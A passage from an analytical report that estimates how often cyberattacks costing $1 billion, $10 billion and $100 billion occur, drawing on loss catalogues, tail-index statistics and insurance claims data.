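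| Yaha | 2003 | $21.7 billion | $11.1 billion | 1 |
| Swen | 2003 | $18.1 billion | $9.2–10.4 billion | 2 |
| Mimail | 2003 | $17.5 billion | $8.9 billion | 1 |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | $17.5 billion | $10 billion | 1 |
| Conficker | 2008 | $15.9 billion | $9–9.1 billion | 4 |
| NotPetya | 2017 | $13 billion | $3–57 billion | 5 |

Most of these were email worms, which spread when people opened an attachment or a link. They did damage mainly by flooding networks with traffic, sending spam or switching off security software, and few destroyed data as NotPetya did.

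Of the 24 events, 22 caused losses of at least $1 billion, ten reached $10 billion and none reached $100 billion. The losses total about $356 billion, 82% of it from 1998 to 2004. NotPetya is the only event after 2008 to reach $10 billion. Three of the ten, Swen, Mimail and Conficker, reach $10 billion only after adjusting for inflation.

### How far to trust the early prices

The largest estimates in the catalogue are the least well supported. Halstead and Righetti found no published calculation behind any of the catalogue's estimates. Many come from "ten worst viruses" articles, which copy figures from one another, so five sources that agree may all trace back to one.

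The cost estimates are very uncertain. For SoBig, the costliest event on the list, witnesses and documents at a US House of Representatives hearing in November 2003 gave figures from $500 million to $30 billion. Johansmeyer used that hearing as one of his sources, yet the lowest SoBig estimate in his table is $30 billion. For Melissa, a 1999 worm, he chose $1.3 billion and set aside the FBI's figure of $80 million as an outlier. The worm's creator admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million of damage.

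Many of the very large early estimates come from one computer security firm, Mi2g, which used a model that it never published. Johansmeyer used Mi2g's figures to choose or confirm the prices for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which together make up 57% of the catalogue's total. Critics at the time accused the firm of inflating its numbers to attract attention and customers. Johansmeyer still finds it credible, partly because its estimates look modest compared with later predictions and partly because it sometimes played down a threat, but neither reason is strong evidence that the figures were right.

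Halstead and Righetti compared the trend in Mi2g's data with a yearly survey by the FBI and the Computer Security Institute, which asked hundreds of American organisations about their losses. Mi2g's data imply that damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while the survey shows a 1.6-fold rise in the cost of computer crime. If the catalogue's figure for 1999 is right and losses grew as the survey suggests, the attacks of 2003 cost about $4 billion, not $120 billion. The true amount remains uncertain because the survey was incomplete and covered only the United States, but those limits alone can't easily explain such a wide gap. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the pre-2005 estimates were too high by a factor of ten or more.

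Conficker came later, but its estimated loss of $15.9 billion is open to similar doubt. It infected millions of computers, but the criminals who built it never used it for a significant attack, apparently because they feared arrest. Almost all of the loss would therefore have to be the cost of clean-up and precautions.

If every price from before 2005 is ten times too high, seven of the ten events that reach $10 billion drop below it, leaving Storm Worm, Conficker and NotPetya. The count at $1 billion falls much less, from 22 to 16, because the biggest early worms would still have cost more than $1 billion each. The finding that no attack reached $100 billion is also fairly secure. SoBig would need to have cost over a third more than the catalogue says to reach that mark, and the critics all think the catalogue overstates costs.

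### Johansmeyer's reply, and natural disasters

Johansmeyer accepts that his sources had reasons to exaggerate, since security firms wanted customers and publishers wanted readers. He replies that exaggeration would strengthen his conclusion that cyber catastrophes have done far less economic harm than people fear. Even the losses as reported are small next to those from natural disasters.

Johansmeyer compares the catalogue with figures from the reinsurer Munich Re, which put the world's losses from natural disasters in 2024 at $320 billion. That is nearly as much as the cost of every cyber catastrophe since 1998 combined. His slides, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026), give a higher figure for natural disasters in 2024, $635.8 billion. The worst year for cyber catastrophes, 2003, cost a little over $130 billion, far less than either figure. Johansmeyer has also calculated that WannaCry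 and NotPetya together cost about a fifth as much as Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021.

He thinks the gap has a lasting cause. In *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (2025), he argues that cyber damage is easier to reverse. Most cyberattacks leave buildings and machines in place, whereas after a hurricane crews have to reach tens of thousands of broken things, often along blocked roads, and rebuild each one.

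His reply works for his question, because if the true losses are smaller than those in the catalogue, cyber catastrophes have cost the world economy even less, and natural disasters still cost far more. His reply also supports the finding that no attack has yet cost $100 billion.

It does not work for two other uses of the catalogue, the first of which is measuring the trend. Johansmeyer argues that catastrophes have become much less severe since the early 2000s, but this depends on the early prices being roughly right. Using the catalogue's prices, average losses fell from about $42 billion a year in 1998–2004 to $1.4 billion a year in 2009–2025, a 29-fold drop. If the early prices are cut to a tenth, the drop is only about threefold, and 2017 becomes a worse year than 2003. Losses may still have really declined, but the size of the decline is very uncertain.

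Inflated cost estimates also make the base rate of $10 billion attacks too high. Although they make Johansmeyer's conclusion cautious, they would make a claim such as "a $10 billion attack happens every three years" alarmist.

### The four events of 2023 and 2024

The latest events in the catalogue are better documented, but their prices still depend on choices that matter at the $1 billion mark.

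*MOVEit.* In 2023 criminals stole data from many organisations through a flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files. Press and industry sources estimated the cost at $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion by multiplying the number of stolen records by $165, a standard cost per record published by IBM. Johansmeyer shows that this method fails, because it implies that Wilton Re, a fairly small reinsurer, lost about $198 million, nearly 80% of a year's premiums, without anyone noticing a crisis there. He instead asked several insurers, who all thought the total was below $1 billion. He still entered it as $1 billion, so the attack may not belong among the billion-dollar events.

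*Change Healthcare.* The catalogue lists $1.6 billion for the 2024 attack on this American company, which handles payments between health providers and insurers. That is the top of the range of losses that its owner, UnitedHealth, expected to bear. It leaves out losses to clinics and pharmacies that could not get paid, so the full cost was probably higher.

One consultancy estimated that the attack on CDK, whose software many American car dealerships use to run their business, cost the dealers nearly $1 billion. In an earlier article, *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer put the cost at about $2 billion.

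*CrowdStrike.* In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Parametrix, which models cyber risk, estimated the loss at $5.4 billion, while Cyence gave a range of $1 billion to $3 billion and a best estimate of $1.7 billion. Johansmeyer chose Cyence's figure because Parametrix's fitted poorly with what insurers were reporting. The event was not an attack, so it should not count towards a base rate for attacks, but it is useful evidence of how much harm can come from one widely used product.

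The costs of these four events in Johansmeyer's catalogue add up to $5.3 billion. His 2025 article gave $8 billion to $10 billion for the same four, which is 1.5 to 1.9 times as much, even though these were recent events that he had followed closely.

### Jaguar Land Rover and other single victims

The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in late August 2025 may be the costliest since NotPetya, but the catalogue leaves it out. It forced the company to shut down its computer systems and stop production worldwide. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyber events by their cost, estimated that the attack cost the United Kingdom £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The Centre said it appeared to be the most economically damaging cyber event ever to hit the country.

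The Centre started with the lost production. The British plants stopped production for about five weeks, making nearly 5,000 fewer vehicles a week, which cost the company £108 million a week. The Centre then added losses from a slow recovery until January 2026, the cost of rebuilding the computer systems, and the losses of dealers and suppliers, including nearly a thousand companies that supply the carmaker directly. The attack affected more than 5,000 British organisations. The Centre published its figure during the recovery, so it had to assume how fast production would return and that the main suppliers would stay solvent. It left out the company's foreign plants and suppliers, so the worldwide loss was larger.

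Johansmeyer excludes the Jaguar Land Rover attack because it had one direct victim. He explains in his slides that such losses do not necessarily have the wide secondary effects of an event with many direct victims. This attack did, which is why the Centre classed it as systemic. The catalogue includes Change Healthcare and CDK, although in each case the attackers broke into one company and the harm spread to businesses that depended on it. The main difference is that those businesses were customers, while the ones that depended on Jaguar Land Rover were suppliers. The number of direct victims is irrelevant to whether a single incident meets a legal threshold of $1 billion, so a count made for that purpose has to include the attacks he excludes.

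At least two others qualify. Johansmeyer puts the cost of the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, at $1.4 billion. North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Surnow separates losses to companies from losses to economies, and these two attacks mainly caused losses to companies. Much of Equifax's cost came from legal settlements and court-ordered security improvements, and the Bybit theft transferred money rather than destroying it, so an economist might count neither at full value. But under a law that refers to property damage or loss, the Bybit theft is one of the clearest cases on record.

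No attack in 2026 appears to have a published loss estimate close to that of the Jaguar Land Rover attack. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) lists attacks on FIFA, a US Air Force cloud platform and Britain's welfare department, whose online benefits and pensions services went down in late November. Estimates often take months, so a large one could still emerge. *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a change that would make expensive attacks more likely, because stopped production accounts for most of the Jaguar Land Rover loss.

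The year's biggest breach by number of records also shows that a headline figure can be a poor guide to cost. Attackers claimed to have taken data on 275 million people from Canvas, an education platform, in April. Stevenson reports that public filings confirm about 18,400. Pricing the breach at $165 a record, the method that went wrong for MOVEit, gives about $45 billion using the attackers' claim and about $3 million using the confirmed number.

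### From counts to rates

The table shows these counts as yearly rates. The middle column uses Johansmeyer's catalogue as published. The last column covers only the years since 2009, excludes CrowdStrike, and includes Equifax, Bybit and Jaguar Land Rover as additions.

| Cost of one event | Catalogue, 1998–2025 (28 years) | Attacks only, 2009–2025 (17 years) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | 22 events, about four every five years | 8 events, about one every two years |
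| $10 billion or more | 10 events, about one every three years | 1 event, one in 17 years |
| $100 billion or more | None | None |

The rates of attacks costing at least $1 billion are fairly similar in the two periods. Without MOVEit and CDK, the two attacks closest to that threshold, the recent rate would be about one every three years. The true rate could also be higher, because the three added attacks are well-known cases, not the results of a systematic search. All eight recent attacks have happened since 2017, which is nearly one a year, though better reporting may explain part of that. So attacks this costly happen regularly, and did so before AI models could do much to help attackers.

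At the $10 billion threshold, the estimated rate of attacks depends almost entirely on whether one accepts the early cost figures. The recent rate is based only on NotPetya, which would fall below the threshold on GovAI's cruder estimate. A single event also leaves the true rate very uncertain. If attacks this large occur independently and at a constant rate, a true rate as high as one every three and a half years would still produce at most one event in 17 years about 5% of the time. Starting the period in 2009, just after the last of the large early events, also makes the recent rate look lower than a start date chosen in advance would have.

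At $100 billion there is nothing to count, but the absence of events still sets a limit on the rate. Under the same assumptions, the chance of seeing no event in *T* years when the true rate is *r* per year is

*chance of no events = e^(−r × T)*

This chance falls to 5% when *r × T* is about 3. This gives the rule of three: after *T* years without an event, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/*T*. For 28 years, the limit is 3/28, or 0.107 a year, about one event every nine years.

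That figure is an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. Excluding the early years as too different from the present raises the bound, because it leaves less evidence. If we count only the 17 years since 2009, the bound rises to about one event every six years.

The upper limit on frequency is also the same for every loss that no attack has reached. The record is consistent with a $100 billion attack as often as once every nine years, and the same limit applies to losses of $200 billion, where OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins, and $1 trillion. Larger losses are presumably rarer, but a count of zero cannot show how much rarer.

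## Estimating how heavy the tail is

Statisticians usually estimate how often a $100 billion attack might happen by measuring how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, then assuming the pattern continues past the largest loss on record. Johansmeyer's 24 events are too few to show such a pattern clearly, so statisticians use databases with thousands of ordinary incidents.

### The Advisen loss data

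Many studies rely on one commercial database, built for the insurance industry by the data company Advisen (now Zywave). It holds more than 150,000 incidents drawn from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses it to show that the number of incidents that became public each quarter rose from about 450 to about 3,000 between 2008 and 2024.

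Most of these incidents cost far less than a catastrophe would. Among those from 2015 to 2024 with a known loss, the median was $603,000, and one in 20 cost more than $32 million. A few huge losses raised the mean to $14 million, 23 times the median.

Losses have also grown. Cyentia estimates that the median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, and the 90th percentile from $6.0 million to $28.5 million, all in 2024 dollars. But the $2.9 million is the end of a fitted trend line, and Cyentia also reports a 2024 median of $950,000 elsewhere in the study, so the typical loss has perhaps risen fivefold rather than 15-fold. The study's headline that extreme losses rose fivefold to $32 million combines the growth of the 90th percentile with the level of the 95th.

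Cyentia Institute's separate 2020 study of extreme losses, *Information Risk Insights Study, Xtreme Edition*, covers the 100 largest incidents of the previous five years, which cost $18 billion in total. They averaged $180 million, so most of even these extreme losses were well below $1 billion. Cyentia described a 2026 edition as forthcoming in the abstract of a talk, *A Tale of Two Tails*, but it had apparently not come out by early December.

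Nearly every entry in the database records a single organisation's loss, so NotPetya would appear as a set of separate company losses, not as one event.

### Two curves that fit the same losses

Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, used an earlier version of the data, with 132,126 incidents from 2008 to 2020. Only 4,667 of them had a loss figure. To these losses they fitted a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows the familiar bell curve. This shape tends to arise when a loss is the product of several factors, such as the number of machines affected, the days they are out of use and the cost per day. Its mean is

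*mean = median × e^(σ²/2)*

where σ measures how widely the logarithms spread. The fitted curve has a median of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million, about 160 times as much, which implies a σ of about 3.2. With those values, 1.6% of losses should exceed $100 million and 0.20% should exceed $1 billion. The actual shares were 1.4% and 0.17%, so the curve fits well, although 0.17% is only eight losses.

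The main alternative is the *Pareto* distribution, also called a power law. Above some minimum loss *m*, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

*P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α*

The exponent α is the tail index. A loss ten times as large is 10^α times as rare, or about five times as rare if the index is 0.7, ten times if it is 1 and 32 times if it is 1.5. In the data that Shevchenko and colleagues used, the share of losses falls from 1.4% above $100 million to 0.17% above $1 billion, a factor of about 8.2. The tail index over this range is the base-10 logarithm of this factor, about 0.92.

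Both curves match the data up to $1 billion but diverge above that. Under a Pareto curve with an index of 0.92, losses become 8.2 times rarer with every tenfold rise in size. The lognormal curve falls more steeply as losses grow, so they become about 13 times rarer between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 21 times rarer between $10 billion and $100 billion. From $1 billion to $100 billion, losses become 68 times rarer under the Pareto curve and about 260 times rarer under the lognormal. Eight losses above $1 billion are too few to show which curve is right.

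### Why an index of 1 is a dividing line

A Pareto distribution with index α and minimum value *m* has a mean of α × *m* ÷ (α − 1) if α is above 1. If α is 1 or lower, the mean is infinite.

To see why, divide the losses into tenfold bands ($1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on). If the index is 1, losses in each band are a tenth as common as in the band below but ten times as large, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. There is no last band, so the total grows without limit. If the index is 0.7, each band adds twice as much as the one below it. If it is 1.5, each band adds only about a third as much, so the total is finite.

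Actual losses cannot be infinite, but an index of 1 or lower means that the average of past losses is a poor guide to future ones, because a new record can exceed all earlier losses combined. The data look somewhat like this. Shevchenko and colleagues found that the largest 0.5% of losses, about 23 of them, added up to roughly as much as all the others. An insurer that set its premiums from the average of a few quiet years would probably charge too little, and anyone who estimated expected harm from those years would probably underestimate it.

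### How to estimate the index

The standard tool is the Hill estimator. The analyst picks a threshold, takes every loss above it, and computes

*α = 1 ÷ average of ln(loss ÷ threshold)*

Suppose the threshold is $1 billion and three losses exceed it, at $2 billion, $4 billion and $8 billion. The logarithms of their ratios to the threshold are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the index is 1/1.39, or 0.72. Larger losses would raise the average and lower the index, and a lower index means a heavier tail.

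Choosing the threshold is the hard part. The standard error of the estimated index α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses used. With 100 losses and an index of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.1, which is too wide to tell whether the mean is finite. A lower threshold narrows the interval by including more losses, but ordinary losses may not follow the pattern of the tail. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) reports an index as low as 0.09 for the information industry, from a fit that starts at the smallest recorded loss, $1. That figure describes losses of every size, so extrapolating from it would badly exaggerate the danger.

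Applying the same method to the ten events in Johansmeyer's catalogue that cost $10 billion or more gives a tail index of 1.0. Even if every loss estimate is correct, the interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.7.

### Why studies disagree about the mean

Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, estimated the index in three databases: Advisen's, a collection of operational losses above $100,000 from the software company SAS, and a list of data breaches from the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. They relied mainly on fitting a line to losses ranked by size, a method related to the Hill estimator, because it reduced a downward bias in their simulations. They concluded that cyber losses have an infinite mean in most cases.

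Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analyzed complaints to the Gendarmerie, the force that polices France outside its big cities, and reached the opposite conclusion. Of 208,037 complaints between July 2015 and April 2019, 60,985 listed a positive amount of damage. Their model gave a tail index of 1.24, so the mean is finite, which they point out is a necessary condition for insuring the risk.

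| Data | What the losses are | Tail index | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious incidents | Dollars | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| SAS, malicious incidents | Dollars | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| Advisen, negligence | Dollars | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| SAS, negligence | Dollars | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, malicious incidents | Records | 0.43 | 0.38–0.48 |
| Gendarmerie, main model | Euros | 1.24 | 1.21–1.26 |
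| Gendarmerie, Hill estimator | Euros | 1.04 | 0.73–1.82 |

The conflict is smaller than it looks because, for dollar losses from malicious incidents, which matter most here, both ranges Eling and colleagues found include 1. Their best estimates point to an infinite mean, but those estimates use only the 87 largest losses in one database and the 67 largest in the other, and a finite mean remains quite possible.

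The French range is narrow because it reflects how much the result changed when Dacorogna and colleagues left out parts of the data, and does not allow for their choice of model. When they applied the Hill estimator to the same complaints, the range was wide enough to include an infinite mean. The index is also weak evidence about attacks that stop factories, because most victims seem to have been individuals and about 87% of the complaints with a stated loss concerned fraud. The median loss was €522, and the largest was about €8 million, less than a thousandth of NotPetya's cost.

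Another often-quoted index is 0.7, from Maillart and Sornette's 2010 study, one of the earliest to use data on actual incidents. It describes the number of identities lost in data breaches, and would apply to dollar losses only if cost rose in proportion to that number. If a breach 100 times as large cost only ten times as much, an index of 0.7 for identities would become 1.4 for dollars. Cyentia finds that larger breaches cost more but that the relationship is far from proportional, so there is little reason to use 0.7 as a best estimate for dollar losses. It is still a useful pessimistic case, since it lies within both ranges for malicious dollar losses.

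The most reasonable estimate of the tail index for large losses to companies is 0.9 to 1, but the evidence does not show whether the true value is above or below 1.

### Faults in the data

Missing loss figures are the biggest gap in the data. Only 3.5% of the incidents in the study by Shevchenko and colleagues had one. Insurers' claims are more complete, with losses recorded for 55% of the 69,683 claims in Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026). If expensive incidents are more likely to have a figure, the estimated median will be too high. The tail will look too heavy if this bias continues among the largest losses, so that a $1 billion loss is more likely to be recorded than a $100 million one. If both are equally likely to be recorded, the tail index is unaffected.

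Selecting incidents from news coverage makes the typical attack look far more expensive than it is, because journalists write about big incidents. Cyentia Institute compared the database with incidents that Feedly, a threat-intelligence service, had gathered from the media. The median loss in Feedly's 2024 incidents was $28.5 million, 30 times the database's median of $950,000 for the same year.

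Eling and colleagues tested for selection in a different way, using laws that require organisations to disclose data breaches, which American states introduced at different times. If companies had previously disclosed mainly their large incidents, the recorded losses and the size of the victims should have fallen once each law took effect. They found no significant change in most states. This is reassuring about breaches of personal data in the United States, but the laws did not cover factory shutdowns or companies outside the country.

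Reporting delays cause a different error by making recent years look quieter than they were. In Advisen's data, an average of 182 days passed between an incident and its first notice, and another 836 days passed before it entered the database. The count that Shevchenko and colleagues used rises from 4,800 incidents in 2008 to 16,800 in 2016 and then falls. They attribute the fall to late reporting.

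The largest loss figures are the least exact. Peters and colleagues note that figures of $1 billion or more are often rounded, and that courts may award sums that nobody pays in full. These few entries have the most influence on the Hill estimator, so Peters and colleagues recalculated it without some of the largest. The estimates still varied widely, whereas they should have stabilized if a handful of bad figures had caused the heavy tail.

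A minimum size for inclusion, such as SAS's $100,000, is a smaller problem. It raises the mean and median but does not affect the tail index if the analyst's threshold is higher. Leaving out part of each loss matters more. The database mostly records direct costs, whereas most of NotPetya's estimated cost fell on the victims' customers. If every loss were understated by the same factor, the tail index would be right but the exceedance rate would be too low. If harm to others grows faster than direct harm, as seems likely when a large supplier stops working, the true tail is heavier than the recorded one.

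Losses also change over time, and pooling many years can hide this. Cyentia found that the 90th-percentile ransomware loss rose from $5.0 million in 2008 to $27.6 million in 2024. Over the same period, the 90th-percentile loss from other break-ins to computer systems fell from $221 million to $7.4 million, for reasons Cyentia could not identify. A tail index for all 17 years combines both kinds of loss and may not describe either. Eling and colleagues, whose data end around 2020, found that malicious incidents had become exponentially more frequent without a clear change in severity or in the weight of the tail. Risk can rise even if the tail index is stable, because doubling the number of attacks without changing their severity doubles the exceedance rate at every loss size.

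### From $10 billion to $100 billion

With a tail index and a starting rate, the extrapolation takes one line. Since 2009 there has been one attack that cost about $10 billion, in 17 years. If larger attacks follow a Pareto curve, then

*return period at $100 billion = 17 years × (100 ÷ 10)^α*

A $100 billion attack would be expected about once every 85 years with a tail index of 0.7, every 170 years with an index of 1, and every 540 years with an index of 1.5. The chance of at least one such attack in a given decade is then about 11%, 6% or 2%, respectively. The lognormal curve fitted to company losses gives about one every 350 years, because on that curve a $100 billion loss is 21 times as rare as a $10 billion one.

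The answer is just as sensitive to the number of past events that cost at least $10 billion. NotPetya may have cost less than that, in which case there are no such events. WannaCry would be a second one if the British health department's figure for the NHS were a fair guide to its worldwide cost. The table shows the effect of each change and the result at $200 billion, where OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins.

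| Tail index | $100 billion, one past event | $100 billion, two past events | $100 billion, no past event | $200 billion, one past event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 85 years | 43 years | At least 28 years | 140 years |
| 1 | 170 years | 85 years | At least 57 years | 340 years |
| 1.5 | 540 years | 270 years | At least 180 years | 1,500 years |

A second event would halve every figure. When no event has been observed, the rule of three gives only a 95% upper limit on the rate, so the fourth column contains minimum values, not estimates.

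Starting from the eight attacks of $1 billion or more gives a larger count, but it hardly changes the best estimate and makes the range much wider. The curve has to extend over a hundredfold range of losses instead of a tenfold one, which squares the effect of any error in the index. The return period for a $100 billion attack becomes 53 years at an index of 0.7, about 210 at 1 and over 2,000 at 1.5.

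The choice of start year also affects the estimate. Counting from 2017, the year of NotPetya, gives one event in nine years and a return period of 90 years at an index of 1. This estimate could be closer to the present rate if attacks have become more frequent, but starting the count in the year of the event overstates how often such events happen.

Based on these calculations, an attack costing $100 billion might happen once every one or two centuries at recent rates, but once every 40 years or once every 500 years would also be consistent with the evidence.

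### Whether one curve covers both

The extrapolation applies a tail index estimated from losses to single companies to attacks with many victims. That step needs an argument, because different factors limit the harm in each case. A company's loss depends partly on its size, even though the Cyentia Institute finds that the costliest 5% of incidents cost more than the victim's annual revenue. An attack through a common software flaw can also do more harm by reaching more companies.

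*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) proposes leaving out single-company losses and using "cyber kittens", which are small events that hit several organisations at once. It hypothesises that kittens follow the same power law as catastrophes. If so, insurers could measure the many kittens in their claims data and extrapolate to sizes that nobody has seen. Kittens would be a better match for catastrophes than single-company losses are, but the shared power law is an assumption, and the paper illustrates it with synthetic data.

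One can also argue against extrapolating from ordinary attacks at all. In the model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), attackers who want money attack individual targets and cause losses up to some limit, while attackers who want to cause harm attack shared systems and cause a much larger loss. If an attack of the second kind has a 1% chance of happening, the worst 1% of outcomes consists entirely of such attacks, so more data on losses from ordinary crime would not help estimate how bad those outcomes are.

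The result follows directly from the assumption that criminals never cause the largest losses. The attack on Change Healthcare fits this assumption less well, since it was a crime for profit and did systemic damage. But NotPetya was sabotage by a state, which fits the model. If attacks like NotPetya make up the tail, their frequency depends on wars and government decisions, and an index estimated from thousands of company losses is of little use for predicting it.

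### A ceiling on losses

A Pareto curve gives some probability to losses of any size, but actual losses are limited. A worm can damage only machines that run the flawed software, many victims can restore from backups within weeks, and no attack can destroy more than the world owns and produces.

A ceiling makes the mean finite whatever the index, but the mean then depends on where the ceiling is. Take one event of at least $10 billion every 17 years, and suppose that any event that would have passed the ceiling stops there. At an index of 1, the average size of these events is

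*$10 billion × (1 + ln(ceiling ÷ $10 billion))*

With a ceiling of $1 trillion, this is $56 billion, or $3.3 billion a year over 17 years. The table gives the expected annual loss from these events for other values.

| Tail index | Ceiling of $100 billion | Ceiling of $1 trillion | Ceiling of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $2.5 billion | $6.4 billion | $14 billion |
| 1 | $1.9 billion | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
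| 1.5 | $1.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.7 billion |

The ceiling on losses hardly affects the expected loss when the tail index is 1.5, but when the index is 0.7, raising the ceiling from $100 billion to $10 trillion increases the expected loss more than fivefold, even though the past events are the same.

The ceiling can also affect how often large attacks happen. If losses follow a truncated Pareto distribution with an index of 1, in which losses become rarer as they approach the ceiling, a ceiling of $200 billion raises the return period for a $100 billion attack from about 170 years to about 320. A ceiling of $1 trillion raises it to about 190. Severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, would be impossible with the $200 billion ceiling but only rare with the $1 trillion one. We can't tell from past losses which ceiling is more realistic, because no attack has come close to either. An estimate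 would have to be based on how many machines share a flaw, how quickly their owners could recover, and how much economic activity would stop in the meantime.

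## What insurers have paid and what their disaster scenarios assume

Insurers pay for some cyberattacks, and they must hold enough capital to survive one much worse than any so far. Their claims records document well what ordinary attacks cost. Past losses can't show how large a single loss could become, and insurers' disaster scenarios are among the few published attempts to estimate that.

### What a claim leaves out

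A claim records what a policy covers, which can be much less than what the victim lost. Suppose a company loses $30 million in an attack and its policy has a $10 million limit and a $1 million deductible, the part the company must bear itself. The insurer pays $10 million, and an analyst who adds the deductible back, as Verizon does, records a loss of $11 million. Many policies also have sublimits, which are lower caps on particular costs such as an outage at a supplier. Verizon therefore treats its figures as a floor. It also leaves out claims too small to exceed the deductible, so the typical loss in its data is larger than the loss from a typical incident.

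*Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) cites an estimate that insurance covers about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. The figure is very rough, because estimates of the world's total losses run from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year. Insurance covers far more of the losses of organisations that buy it and make a claim. The broker Willis studied 5,500 such claims and found that insurance covered more than 95% of the average data-breach loss and 90% of the average loss to a victim's own business (Insurance Journal, *Doing its Job*, 2026). The 1% is so much lower because it also takes in victims without a policy and losses that policies exclude.

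Insured companies also tend to be better defended, partly because insurers demand it. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that losses among insured German companies rose by about 70% in four years, while the economic damage from cybercrime in Germany rose by 250%.

Exclusions matter most for rare, extreme losses. According to Currat and colleagues, cyber policies commonly exclude war, hostile acts by states, failures of infrastructure such as power grids and undersea cables, physical damage, and bodily injury. At least one of these exclusions would apply to several of the worst attacks that AI developers worry about.

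NotPetya shows how much policy wording affects what insurers pay. About 85% of the insured losses came through property policies that neither included nor excluded cyberattacks, and Merck and Mondelez fought their insurers for years over war exclusions. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has since required policies to state whether they cover cyber losses, and has issued guidance on excluding state-backed attacks even outside a war. Courts may not have tested these exclusions yet, but if they hold, a repeat of NotPetya could produce fewer claims than the original even if it did more damage.

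### Typical claims and the largest insured loss

Cyber insurance is a small market. Worldwide premiums passed $16 billion in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026) uses state regulators' data to put American premiums at about $9.5 billion, with 53% going to claims and related costs. That suggests roughly $5 billion in American claims. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw* puts insured losses in 2025 at a similar $4 billion to $6 billion, up from $500 million in 2019.

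The typical claim is modest, with a median loss of $83,000 among the paid American claims that Verizon studied. One in 40 involved more than $5 million. Among companies with revenue above $250 million, the median was $283,000 and one in 40 claims exceeded $22 million. Claims from compromised or faulty software supplied to many customers made up only 2% of the total, but one in 40 of those exceeded $100 million. Verizon warns that these extreme figures reflect the limits of the policies, so the victims' real losses were larger. The data are therefore least complete for the largest losses, which are the most relevant to a catastrophe.

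Recent trends differ between insurers. Hinton reports that Chubb's average claim from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled to $4.4 million in 2025, while the severity of Allianz Commercial's claims fell by more than half in the first six months of that year. A few large losses can greatly change one insurer's average.

The worst company losses are far outside the usual range of claims. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) describes how the risk-modelling company Cyberwrite compared 26 documented incidents with Verizon's figures. Cyberwrite put the loss from the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare at $3.1 billion, nearly twice the figure in Johansmeyer's catalogue and about 140 times Verizon's $22 million mark. Its model had estimated a 1-in-100 loss of $231 million for a company of that size and sector. Cyberwrite chose its cases because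 they were severe, so one large miss does not prove the model wrong. But Change Healthcare was unusual because so many other businesses depended on it, and a company's size and sector are a poor guide to that.

The largest loss so far under policies written to cover cyber incidents came from an accident, the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which CyberCube's *News & Insights* estimates cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Pal, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory to Quantitatively Estimate and Bound Systemic Cyber Risk*, expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses at large American companies. Even $1.5 billion is less than a tenth of one year's cyber premiums worldwide, so insurers have almost no claims experience with cyber catastrophes.

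### Accumulation and the 1-in-200-year loss

Insurers fear accumulation, in which one shared cause produces many claims at once. If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with an independent 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, it pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $140 million. If all the claims instead come from a single software flaw that hits every customer once a century, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing for 99 years and $10 billion in the other one.

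Real portfolios fall between these extremes. Three companies provide more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a significant outage in 2025, as Currat and colleagues note. To estimate what such a failure would cost, insurers use catastrophe models, which generally work in five steps:

1. List the insured companies, with their size, sector, technology and main suppliers.
2. Draw up a catalogue of possible events, such as a cloud outage or a destructive worm, and give each a yearly probability.
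3. Simulate thousands of years. For each event, work out which companies it hits, for how long and at what cost.
4. Apply the deductibles, limits and exclusions, and add up the claims in each simulated year.
5. Rank the years by total claims. In 10,000 simulated years, the 50th worst gives the 1-in-200-year loss.

Claims that high have a 0.5% chance of occurring in any one year. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year that bad across all their risks combined.

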